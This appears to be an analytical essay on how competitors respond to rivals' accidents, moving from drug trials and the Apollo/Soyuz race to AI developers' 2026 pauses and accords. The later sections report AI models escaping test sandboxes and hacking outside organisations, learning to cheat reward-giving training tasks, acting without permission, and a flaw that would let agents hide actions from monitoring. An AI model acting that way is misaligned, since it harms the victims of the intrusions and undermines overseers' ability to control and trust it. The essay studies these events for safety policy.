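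Soviet officials knew a good deal about the Apollo 1 fire. NASA's review board finished its report on 5 April, 18 days before the launch of Soyuz 1. The report described a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material, with a hatch the crew could not open quickly. Little of this applied to Soyuz, whose cabin held ordinary air. In Krieger's terms, the two programmes competed in the same market with different technology, and drug companies in that position hardly react to a rival's failure.

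The Soviet officials who approved Komarov's flight also had far more relevant warnings from their own program. All three uncrewed tests of Soyuz had gone badly. The first craft could not be controlled properly in orbit, the second attempt ended in an explosion on the launch pad, and the third craft came down with a hole burned through its heat shield. The officials knew about these failures, but the Americans did not have the full story.

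Historians have to infer the motive. They usually emphasise political pressure for a success after two years without a crewed flight, with May Day approaching and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution due that autumn. NASA's halt may have made the opportunity more attractive. But before the fire, Soviet planners already intended to fly a crew in Soyuz, so the timing alone doesn't show that they hurried because of the fire. The record does show that a rival's fatal accident, fully reported, did not make them wait for one clean test.

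Each programme paused crewed flights after its own accident. The Soviet Union did not fly another crew until 26 October 1968, 18 months after Komarov's death. The first crewed Apollo flight took off on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. Komarov's death had no visible effect on NASA's timetable, which depended on the redesign. The two delays were similar in length, so they largely cancelled out, and the United States kept its lead.

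Competition then affected how much risk NASA accepted. In August 1968 its managers proposed sending Apollo 8 around the Moon on the third flight of the Saturn V rocket, the first with people on board. The second flight, in April, had suffered engine failures and severe vibration. Their immediate reason was that the lunar lander was late, which left a gap in the schedule. They also knew of intelligence that the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon, and in September an uncrewed Soviet craft made the trip and returned. Historians disagree about how much Soviet competition influenced the decision. Apollo 8 flew successfully that December.

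Soviet secrecy kept NASA from learning a lesson that might have saved lives. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. The Soviet Union hid his death until 1986. If it had disclosed the death at the time, NASA would have heard about it almost six years before the Apollo 1 fire, when it could still have changed the capsule. After Komarov's death, NASA's administrator, James Webb, publicly asked whether cooperation between the two countries could have saved the lives both had lost.

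### How far the comparison with AI holds

The drug trials suggest that AI companies would react most to accidents involving methods they also use. Leading AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so in this respect they resemble the companies in the first row of Krieger's table. But drug companies can look up which molecule a rival's failed drug acted on, because companies have to register their trials and usually announce when they end a project. An AI company often has to guess what its rival did, so it can more easily conclude that the rival was careless, as Waymo could after Uber's crash and Cruise's accident.

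A deeper difference is who bears the harm. A failed drug costs its maker money, a plane crash kills the airline's passengers, and a fire in an American capsule could not hurt a cosmonaut. Most race models assume a disaster that harms everyone. A drug company that drops a doomed project keeps all the money it saves, so it has every reason to act on what it learns from a rival's failure. Like the labs in Gan's model, an AI company that slows down keeps only part of the benefit. Krieger's results may therefore be close to an upper limit on how much caution AI companies would voluntarily learn from each other.

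When companies share a danger, each also has a reason to care about its rival's next accident, a reason defibrillator makers never had. A company could respond by helping its rival with safety, or by hurrying if it distrusts the rival, as in Tan's formula.

Much of the pressure in these cases came from customers and regulators. Toymakers without recalls also lost sales, and Arizona, California and Boston decided where cars could be tested. These pressures can also act on AI companies after a limited accident, because customers can leave and governments can withdraw permission. They correct nothing after a catastrophe, so the industrial record is a better guide to accidents after which a race continues than to the disasters in the models.

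Finally, most of these failures made the technology look less valuable as well as less safe. A drug that doesn't work is worth nothing to a competitor with the same idea. But an AI model may escape its controls because it is unusually capable, which can leave rival developers both more frightened and more convinced that the technology is worth pursuing. None of the companies in Krieger's data had to weigh a failure of that kind.

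## The AI companies in 2026: what rivals did after OpenAI's accident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped from their test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. No employee had told the models to do this, and OpenAI did not notice for several days (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

OpenAI's accident resembles the one at developer B more closely than a drug failure or a car crash does. OpenAI lost time but stayed in the race, and its rivals heard about the accident while they were developing their own models. It is still a poor natural experiment, because several of those rivals soon disclosed similar accidents.

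### Who slowed down, and when

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| July | Discloses the accident and stops some research work | Anthropic checks its own tests and discloses three incidents |
| 7 August | Pauses some work on Astra, its next model | |
| 14 August | | Anthropic argues that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week training pause | |
| 31 August | | Anthropic discloses a training pause of several weeks |
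| 1 September | | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for approved partners |
| 3 September | Launches GPT-6 Astra | |
| 12–13 September | Altman supports Amodei's call | Amodei calls for slower development, and the heads of other leading developers agree |
| 25 September | Pauses training again | |
| 28 September | News breaks that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | Resumes training | |

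OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped in the summer. Immediately after the accident, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

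Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the announcement describes the two-week pause in the past tense and that OpenAI did not reply to a question about when the slowdown began. Rivals therefore probably learned of the pause only after it ended, too late to decide how to use it.

Anthropic appeared to take the opposite course from OpenAI. On 14 August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI made its announcement four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging.

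On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. The post covers changes made over the previous month, so the pause was probably under way when Anthropic argued that it didn't need one. The pause was compatible with that argument because it covered only some of Anthropic's training, but outsiders could not have known that the company had slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms find it harder to stop together when news of a stop travels slowly.

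OpenAI's delay to Astra was also short. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety rules for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It launched the model 27 days later. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted at the launch that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems.

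OpenAI's second training pause lasted about six days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

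Pausing training does not stop a company from selling models it has already trained. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only days earlier (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, was a different kind of restraint because it kept a new product from customers. OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it behaves as people want, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Gangwar describes the launch as cancelled, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as delayed.

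### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Anthropic was only the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), published on 30 September, includes incidents at Google and Meta but no training pause at either. Google and Meta may have paused privately, as Anthropic did for about a month, but there is no public evidence that they did.

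The first public response from much of the industry was about regulation. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google added their names later. On 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. Perrigo interprets both moves as an effort to prevent a government crackdown on open models.

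Nvidia and Hugging Face used the accident to promote open-weight models. Models of the AI race leave out this way of exploiting a rival's trouble. Nvidia argued that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face provided an example, saying it had detected the break-in only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to assist.

Open publication could in theory slow a race. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. But real releases are late and incomplete, and an alliance to share defensive tools is even further from full, immediate publication.

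The accident gave Chinese developers some good publicity, because one of their models had helped the victim. It also happened while the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on the leading Chinese models. Neither fact shows whether any Chinese laboratory trained faster or slower as a result.

### Did the margin move?

OpenAI's two announced training pauses add up to less than three weeks. In the dynamic example, the setback that made a leader race permanently was 0.3 units of capability, or about 11 months if a unit of time is three years. In the extension of Gan's model, even a four-month setback hardly changed a rival's incentive. The theory therefore predicts almost no margin effect from pauses this short, and Anthropic's own pause would have offset part of that effect.

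OpenAI's new safeguards could eventually delay it more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that work uses roughly 20 percent more computing power when it is monitored. If all of its capability research were monitored and its total computing power stayed fixed, that research would get 83 percent of the computing power it had before. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, progress would be about 9 percent slower. After about five months, OpenAI would have lost as much time to monitoring as it did to the two-week pause. This is an upper limit, because the monitoring doesn't cover everything, and Anthropic has added similar controls.

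Release dates don't show a large change either. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI launched Astra. Public capability rankings would be a better measure, but they compare only released models, so a training run delayed in August would not affect them until the resulting model was due.

Reece mentions that some of OpenAI's users had moved to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for its price and quality. He credits the computing power Anthropic was renting from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. This is one developer's impression, but if he is right, Anthropic gained users for a reason unrelated to the accident.

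Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 comes closest to showing that a rival pressed ahead. Anthropic released the model without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access for testing, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A company in a hurry might do this. But Anthropic gave access to similar American organisations and restricted the model to approved partners. Critics saw a sign of protectionism among American developers, which has little to do with OpenAI's accident.

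The accident also revealed that OpenAI had a more advanced model than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time. This unreleased model was one of the two involved. In the one-shot model of the race, a leader that learns its rival is closer than it thought becomes less careful. No rival publicly gave OpenAI's capability as a reason to speed up, although a company would be unlikely to admit this.

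### A warning that started a search

The evidence for the risk effect is clearer. Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own investigation in July, which uncovered the three incidents it reported on 30 July. In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic also concluded from OpenAI's account that it needed to strengthen its sandbox, the isolated environment where it tests models.

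OpenAI's accident was evidence of the danger, and it also led Anthropic to look for accidents of its own. What Anthropic found was further evidence. In the earlier example, an accident at a careful rival raised A's estimate of the danger to 56 percent. If A then searches its records and finds an accident that carelessness could also explain, the estimate rises to about 66 percent. If A finds no accident, the estimate falls.

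Companies needed the search because they often did not know what their models had done. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, but Google confirmed it only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website on 18 June, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

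Rivals had reason to learn from the accident, because part of the cause was a method they shared. OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that models train on. If a task rewards cheating, a model can learn to pursue a high score by harmful means.

Anthropic tested this explanation. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own practice tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. It then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some based on details OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face accident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

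This result makes it harder for a rival to dismiss the accident as OpenAI's carelessness. It also shows the value of disclosure, since Anthropic could not have built those scenarios without OpenAI's account. But Anthropic chose tasks it already knew were faulty, so the experiment shows that such tasks can produce this behaviour, not that they caused OpenAI's accident.

Rivals still had grounds for treating their own cases as less serious. Of the incidents reported by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model breaking out of a closed test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In the others, somebody had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed to its three incidents, because they happened in a contractor's test environment.

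Irregular, a startup that tests AI models for security risks, was the contractor that ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models hacked other companies. Its spokesperson said that Meta's incident involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Some of these incidents trace back to one supplier's mistake, so they aren't independent warnings about AI. They are better evidence of how readily a model will misuse access than of how easily it can escape.

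The caution was also narrow, in that the companies mainly tried to make the same work safer rather than do less of it. Anthropic paused the practice tasks it thought riskiest and the tests most like the ones that had gone wrong, then restarted most of them with better monitoring. It has since signed an agreement that it says will give METR access to records and employees for an initial eight weeks.

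### Other reasons for the pauses

OpenAI attributed its pause to both the accident and the early results for Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's rules required it to pause development if a model reached the Critical level. Astra was not involved in the accident, so OpenAI might have paused in August even without the Hugging Face accident.

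Anthropic had already slowed down before the accident, so it was evidently willing to interrupt its work without a rival's accident to prompt it. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Also in April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists this transfer among the changes that followed the incidents, but Anthropic's post dates it to the spring.

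Employees pressed for restraint too. In late July, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within hours. Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

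Politicians added to the pressure. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses, and none of these pressures explains why on its own. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the same letter, their companies had similar incidents, and Congress could have regulated them just as easily. One difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion.

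A planned stock-market listing can push a company to slow down or to speed up. A serious accident just before the sale would be disastrous, and investors may want proof that management is in control. But Bensinger and Seetharaman report that the planned listings were also part of the reason companies released models so quickly. As a result, according to Nolan, each company tried to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that customers left.

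Release dates don't reliably reflect the companies' own choices, because the government had begun to influence those dates before the accident. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an order President Trump signed in June asking developers to share new models with the government 30 days before general release. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI then staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, and customers needed government clearance to use it.

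### Amodei's call and three ways to read it

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. Microsoft's chief executive also joined the call.

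One reading is that the companies were truly alarmed. They gave up weeks of training, some computing power and, in OpenAI's case, a finished model. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, and AI stocks fell after the call. Alarm also fits the warnings from staff who had no obvious commercial reason to give them. It fits less well with the launch of Astra on the same day OpenAI admitted its control was slipping, or with how soon most of the paused work resumed.

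Martin favours a second reading, in which each company is willing to slow down only if the others do. He compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Anthropic had moved in this direction before the accident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. A commentary from Fudan University describes an Anthropic proposal for the leading labs to slow down or pause together.

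Anthropic wrote in its August post that a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that pacing the whole field requires coordination that others can verify. Altman likewise wrote that the field would have to agree on shared standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Each company did slow down on its own, which a strict prisoner's dilemma rules out, but only briefly and when there was little to lose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of one-off decisions.

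A more suspicious reading is that restraint protects the companies already in front. A rule that slowed everyone would preserve their lead, and costly tests would be hardest on small developers and those who give their models away. After the accident, Amodei called for the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release. Anthropic also did not sign the July letter or join Nvidia's alliance for open-source tools. But the tests would cover Anthropic's own closed models too, and Amodei said he would not support a ban on open ones. The fall in AI stocks suggests investors did not expect the leaders to profit from a slowdown.

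Conditional commitment fits the record best, because it explains why the companies asked everyone to slow down a lot but slowed only a little themselves. They may also have been alarmed, since a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still race if it expects its rivals to.

### How governments read it

Unlike the industry's leaders, Trump opposed slowing down. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and argued that any slowdown would only benefit China. On the weekend of OpenAI's second pause, he said the United States would not slow down because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

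This is the clearest statement in the record of a front-runner treating a wide lead as a reason to keep racing, although the lead did not come from an accident. The dynamic model includes the same temptation, whereas Parrack and Gan treat such a lead as room to slow down.

Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", Bensinger and Seetharaman report. Trump, by contrast, thought restraint would help China. Both claims could be right, but about different policies. A slowdown by American companies alone would let China catch up, while one that bound both countries could preserve the American lead. A follower therefore has reason to distrust a leader that asks everyone to slow down, even after an accident that should worry both.

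Chinese state media were responding to Amodei, not to the accident. On AI safety generally, China has proposed developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate on keeping the technology safe. Condon does not connect this agreement to Hugging Face. If the two governments carry out the agreement, each could learn from accidents in the other's country. NASA could not learn from Bondarenko's death because the Soviet Union hid it. The agreement would not require either country to develop AI more slowly.

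### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary agreement to adopt four layers of safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Microsoft, whose chief executive had supported the call for a slowdown, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

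The accord could help spread what one company learns from an accident, because all six have promised to accept audits. But it does not change what a company gains by finishing first, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. In that model, if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, but could still choose how fast to develop, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. A common limit on capability research would bring it down to about 4 percent.

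Outside checks can find dangers a company has missed. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the groups had not verified the repairs. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for three weeks.
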